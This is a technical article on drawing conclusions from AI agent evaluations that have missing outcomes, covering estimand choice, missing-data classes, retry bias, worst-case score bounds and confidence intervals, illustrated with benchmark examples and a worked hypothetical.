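# Drawing conclusions from incomplete evaluations of frontier AI systems

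## What an incomplete evaluation can and cannot show

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of problems and uses a fixed rule to score what it does with each one. Developers, government institutes and independent testers evaluate frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, to learn how much skilled work the systems can do and what harm they could cause. Many evaluations end with some results missing because software crashes, time runs out, the testers never get to a whole batch of problems, or the developer closes off the model before they have finished. The evaluator then has a score for part of the test and wants a conclusion about all of it. Statisticians faced the same problem long before AI, in surveys that some people never answered, and much of what they learned applies to AI evaluations.

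### From tasks to a score

Evaluators increasingly test models as agents, which use tools over many steps instead of answering a single question. Such a test consists of tasks, each of which is a problem with a rule for scoring the attempt. A typical example is Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. Each task contains a written instruction, a packaged computer environment with the necessary files, a known-correct solution, test code, and limits on time, memory and processors (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). Software called a harness gives the model the task and its tools, starts the attempt, and records what the model does. When the agent stops, the test code inspects what the agent has left behind and returns a result, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The agent's own report of success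 doesn't count. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A run is one attempt by one system at one task (Anthropic and many others call this a "trial"). A model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often repeat each task several times. The schedule is the list of all the runs the evaluator planned, whether or not they produced a score. The headline figure is usually the average result over that list.

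The average score depends on the model, the harness and the time limit together. Buchanan and colleagues found that switching harnesses changed the score of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 by about 20 percentage points, and that most of the gap closed when they extended the time limits 32-fold. An evaluator therefore has to specify all three when defining the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate.

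When a scheduled run yields no usable score, its result is a missing outcome, and it is no longer obvious how many runs to divide by when computing the average. Evaluators often drop such runs. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does this if the evaluator tells it to continue after errors; by default it aborts at the first one. *Scoring Policy*, part of Inspect's manual, gives an example with four problems, which end in one right answer, one wrong answer, one error during scoring, and one verdict from a grading model that the software cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because it counts only the first two results. If the third problem had instead failed while the agent was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to score the unfinished work and it was wrong, accuracy would have been 1/3.

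The complete-case score is the success rate among scored runs only. Readers should check how many runs it is based on, but even that number can mislead. When Inspect averages two attempts at the same problem, one correct and one unscored, it records a perfect result for the problem and does not count it as unscored in its summary.

### How outcomes go missing

The simplest way for an evaluation to be incomplete is for a single run to fail for reasons outside the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, comes with an unusually full account of such failures. Eight agents attempted 32 tasks three times each, for 768 scored runs. Another 215 runs failed because the connection to the model's provider kept failing, 108 ended when the infrastructure cancelled them, and 26 stopped on other errors or lacked a valid result from the scoring code. The evaluators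 continued or repeated the failed runs until all 768 scheduled runs had a score.

Losses on that scale are not unusual. In a breakdown of how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues set aside roughly 27% of runs because of infrastructure errors. Other evaluations lose few or no runs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), on the failures of agents that use tools, reports scores for 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in one suite of experiments, and *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has scores for all 1,080 of its runs. Its evaluators had planned to report two summaries if any run still had no score after a rerun, one counting it as a failure and the other as a success.

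Some runs start normally but stop early because a time limit expires or a machine crashes, so the evaluator knows only how far the agent had got. Statisticians call these runs censored. The agent may already have done enough to pass. Terminal-Bench's test code, for example, grades whatever a timed-out agent has left behind, and 11.8% of those runs pass. A single failure canause several kinds of gap. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that when the evaluation program itself crashes, some runs have finished, others are still in progress, and others may never have started.

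Other losses remove a whole group of tasks or a whole kind of access. The money may run out before the expensive tasks begin, or the developer may let testers query a model but not read its reasoning. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) examines what happens when evaluators stop early and report a comparison between systems anyway. When a quarter of the tasks were chosen uniformly from SWE-bench Lite (repairs to Python software) or AppWorld (chores across simulated apps), 99.96% of the partial evaluations lacked a task group that the comparison required. On tau-bench, which simulates customer service, an approach that took cost into account used only 11.51% of the full cost on average, but it always missed a required group. It also wrongly rejected a five-point lead in four of the five comparisons where one existed, and did the same in both comparisons with a ten-point lead. Seven comparisons are too few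 for a reliable error rate, but they show that a cheap subset can reverse a conclusion.

### Eighty scores out of a hundred

A hypothetical evaluation has 100 scheduled runs, one per task. The evaluator has sorted the tasks into three groups, or strata, by their recorded length, meaning the time a skilled person would need to complete each one.

| Task length | Scheduled | Scored | Passed | Missing |
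|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 38 | 34 | 2 |
| Medium | 40 | 32 | 18 | 8 |
| Long | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 54 | 20 |

The complete-case score is 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. What would the score on all 100 have been?

The 67.5% figure may be too high, because long tasks make up a fifth of the schedule but only an eighth of the scored runs, and the system does worst on them. That inference depends on the ten missing long runs going about as badly as the ten scored ones. Nothing in the table supports this assumption, and the missing runs may have been going much better.

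### Why more runs do not fill the gap

Every evaluation has some sampling uncertainty. A system that passes a given task half the time will pass or fail any single run by chance, and a different set of 100 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to conflate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. Repeating runs reduces the uncertainty from chance variation between runs, and adding tasks reduces the uncertainty from task selection. Enough data can make either as small as evaluators want.

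Missing outcomes behave differently. Suppose the invented evaluation grows a hundredfold, to 10,000 runs on 10,000 tasks, with the same share lost. The standard error of the complete-case score, which is the typical size of its sampling error, falls from about five percentage points to about half a point. Meanwhile the 20 missing outcomes have become 2,000. In both versions

score on all scheduled runs = 0.80 × 0.675 + 0.20 × q

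where q is the success rate that the missing runs would have had. The larger evaluation pins down the 0.80 and the 0.675 ever more exactly and reveals nothing about q.

Economists call this an identification problem, a limit on what one can learn that persists however large the sample grows. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) uses missing outcomes as a leading example, since a larger sample also contains more missing data. Manski traces the formal distinction between identification problems and those a larger sample can reduce to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 imagined a researcher who already knows the full probability distribution of everything observable. Whatever remains unknown to that researcher is a matter of identification. Only better data can help, which in an evaluation means recovering the results of the lost runs or learning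 something about why they failed.

All of the uncertainty in the question about the 100 scheduled runs comes from the 20 missing results. If all 100 results were available, the answer would be a simple count, with no sampling uncertainty.

### Three classes of missingness

What an evaluator may infer about q depends on whether a run's chance of being lost is related to its result. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which can be stated exactly with some notation. Let Y be the result of a run, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, even if no one observed it. Let R be 1 if the run has a score and 0 if its result is missing, and let X be the recorded features of the run, such as task length.

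Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a missing outcome is unrelated to anything about the task or the result:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0)

If a power cut stops runs at random, the scored runs are a random sample of the scheduled runs, and the complete-case score is off only by chance. The losses in the invented evaluation are unlikely to be random, because short tasks lost 5% of their runs, medium tasks 20% and long tasks 50%. Under a standard chi-squared test, losses this uneven would arise by chance only about 1 time in 5,000.

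Outcomes are *missing at random* when, among runs alike in recorded features, the chance of a missing outcome does not depend on the result:

P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0 | X)

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because the losses can be very uneven. Long runs can crash ten times as often as short ones and still meet the definition, as long as, among runs of the same length, those that would have passed are exactly as likely to crash as those that would have failed.

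Outcomes are *missing not at random* when that last condition breaks, so that for some value of X

P(R = 0 | X, Y = 1) ≠ P(R = 0 | X, Y = 0)

This would happen if, say, successful solutions to long tasks needed more memory and so crashed more often.

The scored runs can provide evidence against the claim that outcomes are missing completely at random, as they do here. They cannot show whether outcomes are missing at random given length, because that would require the results of the missing runs. The evaluator's table would look the same whether all eight missing medium runs would have passed or none would have.

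The classification goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. For inferences based on how estimates vary from sample to sample, he concluded that the missing data must be "missing at random" and the observed data "observed at random". Van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits him with all three classes, although *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that the 1976 paper never mentioned "missing completely at random".

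Writers still use these terms differently enough to cause confusion. Rubin's condition applied only to the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later writers, like the formulas above, require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Manski calls outcomes missing at random when the loss is independent of the result even without conditioning on recorded features. Under that definition, the complete-case score needs no correction for task length. *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) uses 1 instead of 0 to mark missing data and extends the three classes to data with structured gaps, such as those left when an evaluation never reaches a whole group of tasks.

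### Partial identification

According to Manski, an economist now at Northwestern University, researchers with gaps in their data spent most of the twentieth century adopting whatever assumptions would give them a single number, often knowing that they could hardly defend them. Under partial identification, researchers instead make only assumptions they can defend, and accept a range if the data and those assumptions imply nothing tighter. Early examples include Ragnar Frisch's 1934 bounds for regressions with badly measured variables and a worst-case treatment of survey nonresponse that the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed in 1954. Cochran later judged that the latter gave errors too large to be useful. Formal analysis of missing outcomes began with a 1989 paper in which Manski bounded the answer without assuming anything about why outcomes were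 missing, and a systematic literature developed in econometrics during the 1990s. It centers on the identified set, which contains every value of the estimand that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, treat a single-number answer as the special case in which that set contains one point, and warn against choosing assumptions just to reach it. Manski calls the underlying trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, because inferences become less believable as assumptions get stronger. Researchers in this tradition therefore begin with the weakest assumptions and study separately how much each stronger one narrows the range, so that a reader who rejects an assumption can see what can be concluded without it.

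## Deciding which runs count as missing

An evaluator who wants to bound a score must first count the missing outcomes, and that count depends on the estimand as well as the logs. Suppose an agent has two hours for a task and is still editing files when the time runs out. If the estimand is what the system delivers within two hours, the run is a failure, because the agent delivered no working solution. If the estimand is what the system could do with enough time, the outcome is missing, because nobody knows how the run would have ended.

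Crashes and refusals can also be counted as either failures or missing results. An agent that uses up the machine's memory has failed on that machine, but might have finished on one with more memory. Evaluators usually treat a result as missing when the connection to the model's provider drops, but a company deciding whether to rely on that provider might reasonably count the outage as a failure. A customer who needed the work done will see a refusal as a failure, but a tester checking whether the model has a dangerous skill learns much less from it, since a more determined user might get around the refusal.

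### Six timeouts

In the invented evaluation, 54 of the 100 scheduled runs passed, 26 failed and 20 have no score. If all 20 outcomes are missing, the score on the full schedule lies between 54% (none of the 20 would have passed) and 74% (all would have). If 6 of the 20 ran out of time and the estimand is success within the time limit, those 6 runs are failures. That leaves 14 outcomes missing and narrows the range to 54–68%. The complete-case score falls from 54 out of 80 (67.5%) to 54 out of 86 (62.8%).

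The range is narrower because the question is narrower, and the evaluator has learned nothing new about the agent. The range for success without a time limit is still 54–74%. An evaluator who chooses the estimand after seeing the results can therefore narrow the range or raise the headline score without collecting more data.

Even when the evaluation measures success within the time limit, counting every timeout as a failure can be too harsh, because an agent may finish the task and then keep checking its work until time runs out. If the evaluator had graded the work the 6 timed-out agents left behind, as Terminal-Bench does, and found one pass, the range would be 55–69%.

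### How clinical trials draw the line

Drug trials face a similar problem when patients stop taking the drug, add another medicine or die before the final measurement. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, published its answer in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). It uses the term "intercurrent events" for events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist at all. Under the guideline, trial designers must decide how to treat such events when they define the estimand, before they design the rest of the trial. (In the United States, the FDA issues the text as nonbinding guidance.)

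A patient's withdrawal from the study leaves missing data, which statisticians handle in the analysis; it is not an intercurrent event. ICH gives the example of two people in a cancer trial. One switches treatments, and the designers have to specify in the estimand how that counts. The other has had no outcome event by the time the trial ends, which is a missing-data problem. Which data count as missing depends on the estimand, because once the designers have fixed it, they know which measurements they need, and any of those they fail to collect are missing.

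The guideline offers several strategies for intercurrent events. Under a "treatment policy" strategy, researchers use the patient's measurement whether or not the event happened. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, they estimate what the measurement would have been without the event. They can also make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting death as a bad result.

All three strategies can be applied to a time limit. Grading whatever the agent has left at the deadline is a treatment policy strategy. Counting every timeout as a failure makes the timeout part of the outcome. The outcome is missing only under the hypothetical strategy, which asks how the agent would have done with more time. The treatment policy strategy requires something to measure after the event, so it generally does not work for terminal events such as death, as ICH notes. It also does not work if a crash has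 wiped the agent's files.

A trial may treat events differently depending on their type or cause. For example, a patient may stop taking a drug because it is toxic or because it does not work. If the estimand distinguishes the two, investigators have to record the reason accurately. Evaluators likewise need to log why a run stopped, because a program the agent wrote and a fault in the evaluator's cloud service can both crash the container.

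ICH also notes that intercurrent events happen in ordinary medical practice, which suggests that evaluators could ask whether an event would also happen to someone using the system for real work. An agent that runs out of memory during evaluation will also run out for users with similar machines. A misconfigured test server affects only the evaluation, so the runs lost to it count as missing. This question does not settle every case, because a time limit may reflect how long a user would wait or only how much the evaluator could afford to spend.

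### Three runs that a safety filter stopped

*Accelerate Bench*, the benchmark on speeding up programs, shows how much the choice of estimand can matter. In version 1.1, 16 agents attempted each of 32 tasks once, and an agent's score is the average share of running time it saved. Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs after flagging them as cybersecurity or biology content. Those runs count as zero, so the model scored 59.4%. Its average on the other 29 tasks was 65.6%.

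Claude Code, the harness in these runs, normally passes such requests to an older Claude model and continues. The evaluators' setup sent every request to the model under test, so this fallback could not work. When they filled the three gaps with results from another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the score was 65.2%.

The 59.4% figure is the score for Opus 5.5 with its filter and no fallback, and 65.2% is a rough estimate of what a customer with a fallback would get. The 65.6% figure covers only the tasks that the filter allowed. None of these figures measures how Opus 5.5 would score on all 32 tasks with the filter off. Because each task is scored from 0 to 1, that score must be between 59.4% and 68.8%. Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, so the ranking of the top two models in the table depends on how one treats the three blocked runs.

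Evaluators differ in how they score tasks that a fallback model completed. According to *Accelerate Bench*, the testing company Vals AI uses a fallback model for one benchmark and reports two scores, one that includes the fallback's results and one that counts those tasks as failures. Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, scores the fallback model's attempts the same way as any others.

### Clean endings and correct answers

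A run that ends abnormally may still have solved the task. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded separately whether each run ended normally with something to grade and whether it succeeded. They tested the model MiniMax M3 on 45 software repair tasks, four times each, in several harnesses. The model succeeded in 56 of 180 runs (31.11%) in DeepAgents and 55 of 180 (30.56%) in OpenAI's Codex CLI. When they counted only successes from runs that also ended normally, DeepAgents fell to 46 (25.56%) and Codex CLI stayed at 55. The original one-run lead meant little, but counting every abnormal ending as a failure would have discarded 10 real successes.

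Conversely, a clean ending is weak evidence of success. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 ended every run properly in Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents it ended just 53% of its runs properly but scored 59, and nearly a third of that score came from the runs that didn't end properly. Where possible, evaluators should therefore grade whatever work a broken run left behind before they count the run as failed or missing.

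Some recorded failures are no more informative than a crash. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench, pass rates on five of them rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, largely because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. A zero from such a test is closer to a missing outcome than to a failure. *Accelerate Bench* removed three candidate tasks for all agents because the scoring code gave every program zero on them. This changes the estimand, since the score no longer covers those tasks, but the change is open and doesn't depend on how any agent performed.

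### Four conventions

After evaluators decide which outcomes are missing, they can score them as zero, drop them, retry the runs or report bounds. Many benchmarks mix these conventions.

*MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether medical agents use written instructions available to them. It gives a zero to any run that times out or ends in an answer the scoring program cannot read, and it divides by the same 154 tasks for every combination of model, harness and condition. Scoring lost runs as zero makes sense if the estimand is what the agent delivers. As a measure of what the agent could do, it assumes that every lost run would have failed. The time limit also varied between batches, starting at 900 seconds for some and 3,600 for others. Hua and colleagues reran the 900-second timeouts with up to 7,200 seconds before giving any zeros.

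*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of workplace questions about spreadsheets, mainly drops missing attempts. Each system gets up to five scored attempts at each of 70 tasks. Attempts that end in an error are excluded, including those that run past 60 minutes or end in a provider failure. However, an attempt that reaches the limit of 200 turns is graded as an empty response, which cannot pass. An agent that takes many quick steps and runs out of turns therefore gets a failure, while the attempt is excluded if the agent takes a few slow steps and runs out of time. If an agent passes a task twice, fails it once and runs out of time twice, its score on the task is 2/3. If it runs out of turns twice instead, its score is 2/5.

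Other evaluators retry incomplete runs. In *EVERYDAY BENCH*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set agents 77 everyday jobs on the live web, such as planning a trip, and repeat any attempt that times out or breaks until one runs cleanly. Their results contain 1,771 runs, one per task for each of 23 systems, so the total doesn't show how many attempts they discarded. *Accelerate Bench* is stricter, replacing a run only if the infrastructure or the connection to the model failed, and scoring timeouts and memory exhaustion as the agent's own results.

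In *SkillsBench*, which measures how much written instructions help agents, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a middle course. They rerun attempts that have no score or that hit a provider's rate limit. They count a timeout as a failure only if no healthy run is available to replace it, so whether a timeout lowers the agent's score depends on what happens in other attempts.

In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) combine retrying with dropping. Their benchmark has 60 software engineering tasks with a five-hour limit, and each model makes three attempts at each task. They discard and rerun any attempt that reaches the limit, even if it already has a grade, and any that ends in an agent or infrastructure error. If no rerun yields a valid grade, they leave the attempt out. A timeout therefore never counts as a failure. The pass rate estimates how often a model succeeds among attempts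 that finish within five hours, which can be much higher than the share of all attempts that succeed within five hours. One model on the leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, has a pass rate of 14.1%, which does not correspond to any whole number of passes out of 180. Heiner and colleagues infer that the rate is based on fewer than 180 attempts, but the leaderboard does not give the number.

The fourth convention is to leave the outcomes missing and report the lowest and highest scores they could produce, as the *AGIBenchmark* evaluators planned to do if reruns failed. The table's last column applies each convention to the invented evaluation, treating all 20 unscored runs as missing.

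| Convention | Who uses it | What it assumes about lost runs | Score in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | Hua and colleagues, after some reruns | All of them would have failed | 54% |
| Drop | Garre and colleagues, except at the turn limit | They would have passed as often as the scored runs | 67.5% |
| Retry | Huang and colleagues; *Accelerate Bench*, except for timeouts; Li and colleagues, for most losses; Heiner and colleagues, who then drop what remains | On any one task, runs that would pass and runs that would fail are equally likely to be lost | 54% to 74%, depending on the reruns |
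| Bound | *AGIBenchmark*, as a fallback plan | Nothing | 54–74% |

The assumption behind dropping missing runs applies when evaluators pool all runs, as in the invented evaluation. Garre and colleagues instead average the pass rates of individual tasks, so their score relies on the same assumption as retrying missing runs.

The choice matters most when many runs are lost, as in the Terminal-Bench failure analysis. Buchanan and colleagues set aside roughly 27% of runs because of infrastructure errors, including crashed sandboxes, interrupted connections to the provider, failed logins and setups that took too long. Excluding these runs is sensible for studying agents' mistakes, but it leaves a large gap in a score meant to cover every run the evaluators started. If half of the remaining runs had passed, the success rate over all the original runs could be from 36.5% to 63.5%.

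Buchanan and colleagues kept the runs that timed out, which made up more than half of all failed runs. Had they dropped these too, they would have removed 68% of the failures in the Claude Code harness but only 18% of those in Google's Gemini CLI.

### Why retrying does not remove the bias

Retrying crashed runs can still bias the results, even though it looks like the most careful of these conventions because it ends with a real score in every slot. If runs that would have succeeded are more likely to crash than runs that would have failed, the same is true of the retries, so the final scores will understate the success rate.

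Suppose a system's true success rate on a task is 50%. Runs that would succeed crash 40% of the time, perhaps because good solutions need more memory, and runs that would fail crash 10% of the time. Out of 100 runs:

- 50 would succeed, of which 20 crash and 30 finish
- 50 would fail, of which 5 crash and 45 finish

Of the 75 clean runs, 30 succeeded, or 40%. The evaluator then repeats the 25 runs that crashed. On average, 7.5 of the repeats finish and succeed, 11.25 finish and fail, and 6.25 crash again. The success rate among the clean repeats is 7.5 out of 18.75, which is again 40%. Further rounds add clean runs at the same success rate, until all 100 slots have a score and 40 of them are successes.

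In general, let p be the true success rate, a the chance that a run that would succeed crashes, and b the chance that a run that would fail crashes. Then

success rate among clean runs = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The formula does not include the number of retries. Unless p is 0 or 1, the result equals p only when a = b. If the crash rates in the example were swapped, the clean runs would show 60% success.

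Retrying also hides the problem. After the first round, the evaluator has 30 passes, 45 failures and 25 missing outcomes, so the success rate in those 100 runs must lie between 30% and 55%. That range is wide, but it contains the true value. After enough retries, the evaluator has a single, incorrect figure of 40% and a results table that doesn't show any outcomes were missing. Evaluators who retry should therefore keep the results of the first attempts and report how many runs they replaced.

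Retrying does correct another distortion, the low weight of long tasks in the complete-case score, because filling every slot restores those tasks to their share of the schedule. It cannot correct the bias that arises when the runs that crash would have succeeded more or less often than other runs of the same task.

### What good records can settle

The accounts for version 1.0 of *Accelerate Bench* are a good model of what to record. They list 768 scored runs, 349 that failed for technical reasons, 65 valid runs that the evaluators did not need, and 13 that they replaced with continuations, for a total of 1,195. The evaluators chose which runs to score by completion time and status, never by result, so readers can rule out that they repeated runs until they liked the score. For version 1.1, they specified the replacement runs in advance and used each replacement's result whatever it was.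 Their policy is to release every run, including the failed ones.

Some of the replacements were continuations, which resume an interrupted session with its history. This weakens the bias in the calculation above, because an attempt that was going well can carry on. But it also loosens the time budget, because each continuation got a new eight-hour limit however long the original run had taken. In an earlier set of 842 runs that included 91 continuations, the original and its continuation typically took about three hours together, but 10 pairs took more than eight.

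Even these records cannot rule out that the interrupted runs differed from those that replaced them. The most common technical failure was a lost connection to the model's provider. An agent that works for longer makes more calls to the provider, so its run is more likely to be interrupted. The scored runs understate what the agents can do if long sessions tend to produce the biggest speedups, and overstate it if agents mostly work for a long time when they are stuck. A count of failures by cause doesn't show which is true.

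The logs of the interrupted runs might help to tell these apart. Agents in *Accelerate Bench* can test their program as often as they like while they work, and most of these tests report the speedup so far. An evaluator could compare the speedups of interrupted and uninterrupted runs of the same task after the same number of hours. If the interrupted runs were already well ahead or well behind, the replacements are poor substitutes for them. Similar speedups would be some reassurance, although the runs could still have diverged after the interruption.

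## Computing the range of scores the data allow

Once an evaluator has decided which outcomes are missing, finding every score the data allow takes only simple arithmetic. The calculation starts from the law of total probability, which splits the average over all scheduled runs into a part from the scored runs and a part from the missing ones. With Y again for a run's result and R = 1 for a scored run:

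E[Y] = E[Y | R = 1] · P(R = 1) + E[Y | R = 0] · P(R = 0)

The only unknown on the right is E[Y | R = 0], the missing runs' success rate (q in the earlier formula). It can't be below 0 or above 1, and substituting those two values gives the worst-case bounds:

E[Y | R = 1] · P(R = 1) ≤ E[Y] ≤ E[Y | R = 1] · P(R = 1) + P(R = 0)

In the invented evaluation, the lower bound is 0.675 × 0.80 = 54%, and the upper bound is 54% + 20% = 74%. Using counts is faster and gives the same answer. If s of N runs succeeded and u have no score, the overall score lies between s/N and (s + u)/N, which here are 54/100 and 74/100.

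The range is as wide as the share of missing outcomes, regardless of how the scored runs went. With 20% missing, a system that passed every scored run has a range of 80–100%, and one that failed them all has a range of 0–20%. Manski derives the same width for a population sampled at random.

The complete-case score always lies inside the range, but seldom in the middle. Suppose a system passes 95% of its scored runs, and 20% of all outcomes are missing. Its range is 76–96%, so the complete-case score of 95% could be 19 points too high but only 1 point too low. When a system passes nearly all of its scored runs, dropping the missing runs can overstate its score by much more than it can understate it.

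The bounds are also sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or a further assumption. If k of the 20 missing runs would have succeeded, the score is (54 + k)/100, and k can be any whole number from 0 to 20. The identified set is therefore the 21 scores 54%, 55% and so on up to 74%, each of which fits everything the evaluator has seen. Kline and Tamer note that an identified set need not be sharp, because analysts sometimes cannot prove that an impossible value is impossible. In the invented evaluation, a range of 50–80% would also contain the true score, but it would include scores that no results from the missing runs could produce.

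Sorting the tasks by length does not narrow the overall range, but it does show where the uncertainty lies.

| Task length | Complete-case score | Range on the full schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 34/38 = 89% | 85–90% |
| Medium | 18/32 = 56% | 45–65% |
| Long | 2/10 = 20% | 10–60% |
| All | 54/80 = 67.5% | 54–74% |

The system did better on short tasks than on medium ones, whatever happened in the missing runs. The drop from medium to long tasks is even larger in the complete-case scores, but the ranges for those two groups overlap, so the system could have done better on the long tasks.

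### Partial credit and repeated runs

The same method works for any score with a known minimum and maximum. *Accelerate Bench*, for example, scores each task from 0 to 1, so with three of 32 runs blocked, Claude Opus 5.5's possible scores spanned 9.4 points.

A run may be only partly graded. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted requirements and, according to the log, the agent met five and missed three, and the grader never checked the other two. The run's score is between 0.5 and 0.7. Kline and Tamer call this interval data. The lower bound on the average score across runs is the average of the lower ends of their intervals, and the upper bound is the average of the upper ends. A fully scored run has the same value at both ends, and a run with no information has 0 and 1.

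For more complicated statistics, setting every missing value to its minimum may not give the lowest result. For example, the drop in success as tasks get longer is steepest if the missing runs on short tasks passed and those on long tasks failed. *Generalized Method of Moments with Partially Missing Data* (Franguridi and Moon, 2026) gives a general procedure for such cases. For each incomplete record, the procedure searches the allowed values for the one that moves the calculation furthest in a given direction. Franguridi and Moon prove that the resulting set is sharp.

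If an outcome has no upper or lower limit, missing values leave its average with no worst-case bound on that side. For example, if an evaluation measures cost in dollars and one run's cost is missing, the average could be arbitrarily high. Manski notes that agnostic analysis then yields nothing about the mean. It can still bound the median, because an extreme value counts only as one value above or below the middle. If 80 of 100 costs are known, the median of all 100 must lie between the 30th and 51st known costs in ascending order.

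Evaluators who run each task several times usually average the results within each task, then across tasks. If every task has the same number of scheduled runs, the formula with s, u and N still applies, with N counting runs. If the numbers differ, a missing outcome affects the average more on a task with fewer scheduled runs. On a single task with two scheduled runs, one correct and one missing, the success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, but Inspect gives the task a perfect score.

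Missing outcomes affect other summaries of repeated runs differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends considering two measures alongside the average: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The paper describes these as optimistic and pessimistic bounds, but the terms refer to how consistently an agent performs, not to missing outcomes. Suppose a task has three scheduled runs, of which one passed and two are missing. The evaluator knows that at least one attempt succeeded, but not whether all three would have. If the one scored run failed instead, the evaluator knows that the agent could not have succeeded on all three, but not whether it would have succeeded on at least one.

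### Adding sampling uncertainty

The 54–74% range has no sampling error if it describes only the 100 scheduled runs. If the 100 tasks are a sample used to draw conclusions about a larger set of tasks, both ends of the range are estimates, because another sample would have produced different numbers of successes and missing outcomes.

*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) shows how to allow for both sampling error and missing data. A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. But the true value cannot be near both ends of a wide range at once. If the true success rate is close to the lower bound, the interval will almost never end too low to include it. The whole 5% can then go to the risk that the interval starts too high, which requires extending it by only 1.645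 standard errors. The evaluator doesn't know which end the true value is near, so they extend the range by 1.645 standard errors at both ends.

In general, let L and U be the estimated bounds, and let s_L and s_U be the standard deviations of the results with every missing outcome set to 0 and to 1 respectively. The interval runs from

L − C · s_L / √N to U + C · s_U / √N

where C solves

Φ(C + √N · (U − L) / max(s_L, s_U)) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

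and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

In the invented evaluation, treating the 100 tasks as a simple random sample:

- s_L = √(0.54 × 0.46) = 0.498, so the lower bound has a standard error of 4.98 points
- s_U = √(0.74 × 0.26) = 0.439, so the upper bound has a standard error of 4.39 points
- C = 1.645, because the range is about four standard errors wide
- the interval runs from 54 − 1.645 × 4.98 = 45.8% to 74 + 1.645 × 4.39 = 81.2%

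The equation for C makes a difference only when few outcomes are missing. If none are missing, it gives the usual 1.96. An evaluator who instead used 1.645 whenever any outcomes were missing could get a narrower interval after losing a result. With 67 successes out of 100 outcomes, the interval would be about 16 points wide if one outcome were missing, compared with 18 points if none were.

Imbens and Manski designed this interval to contain the true success rate in 95% of samples. An evaluator could instead ask for an interval that contains the whole range between the true lower and upper bounds in 95% of samples. This requirement is stricter, and the standard method, which uses a critical value of 1.96 at both ends, gives a wider interval of 44.2–82.6%. The wider interval suits someone who wants to be confident that the reported range includes every success rate the missing data allow,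 but someone who wants to know how well the system performs needs the narrower one.

In the version with 10,000 tasks, the Imbens–Manski interval is still 53.2–74.7%, and nearly all of its width comes from missing data. The conventional interval around the complete-case score narrows to 66.5–68.5%, which is misleadingly precise.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the proof of the 2004 method implicitly requires the width of the range to be unusually easy to estimate when it is close to zero. An average with missing outcomes meets this condition, because if outcomes never go missing, no sample will have any missing, and the analyst will find the correct width of zero every time. Bounds from other sources may not meet it, and Stoye gives a different interval for those. Evaluators who bound more complicated statistics should also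 be wary of the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies. Franguridi and Moon show that it can give invalid results in their setting and supply a corrected version.

### These runs, these tasks, or tasks in general

The 54–74% range describes what happened in the scheduled runs, while the 45.8–81.2% range describes a larger population of tasks. NIST draws a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A report that gives only one range has to specify which, because a reader could easily mistake the 54–74% range for a forecast.

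An evaluator may also want to know how the system would do if it attempted the same tasks again. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with three models and two harnesses. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A worst-case range for one set of runs does not account for this variation. If the goal is to estimate the system's underlying chance of success on each task, the evaluator needs to add sampling error from the runs even though the tasks are fixed.

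Claims about tasks in general are harder to support because few benchmarks are random samples. *AGIBenchmark* uses 24 synthetic tasks that its evaluators wrote. They resampled the tasks 10,000 times to see how much each model's score depended on the mix of tasks, and declined to call the result a confidence interval. The 45.8–81.2% figure calls for the same caution because it is valid only if the 100 tasks are a random sample.

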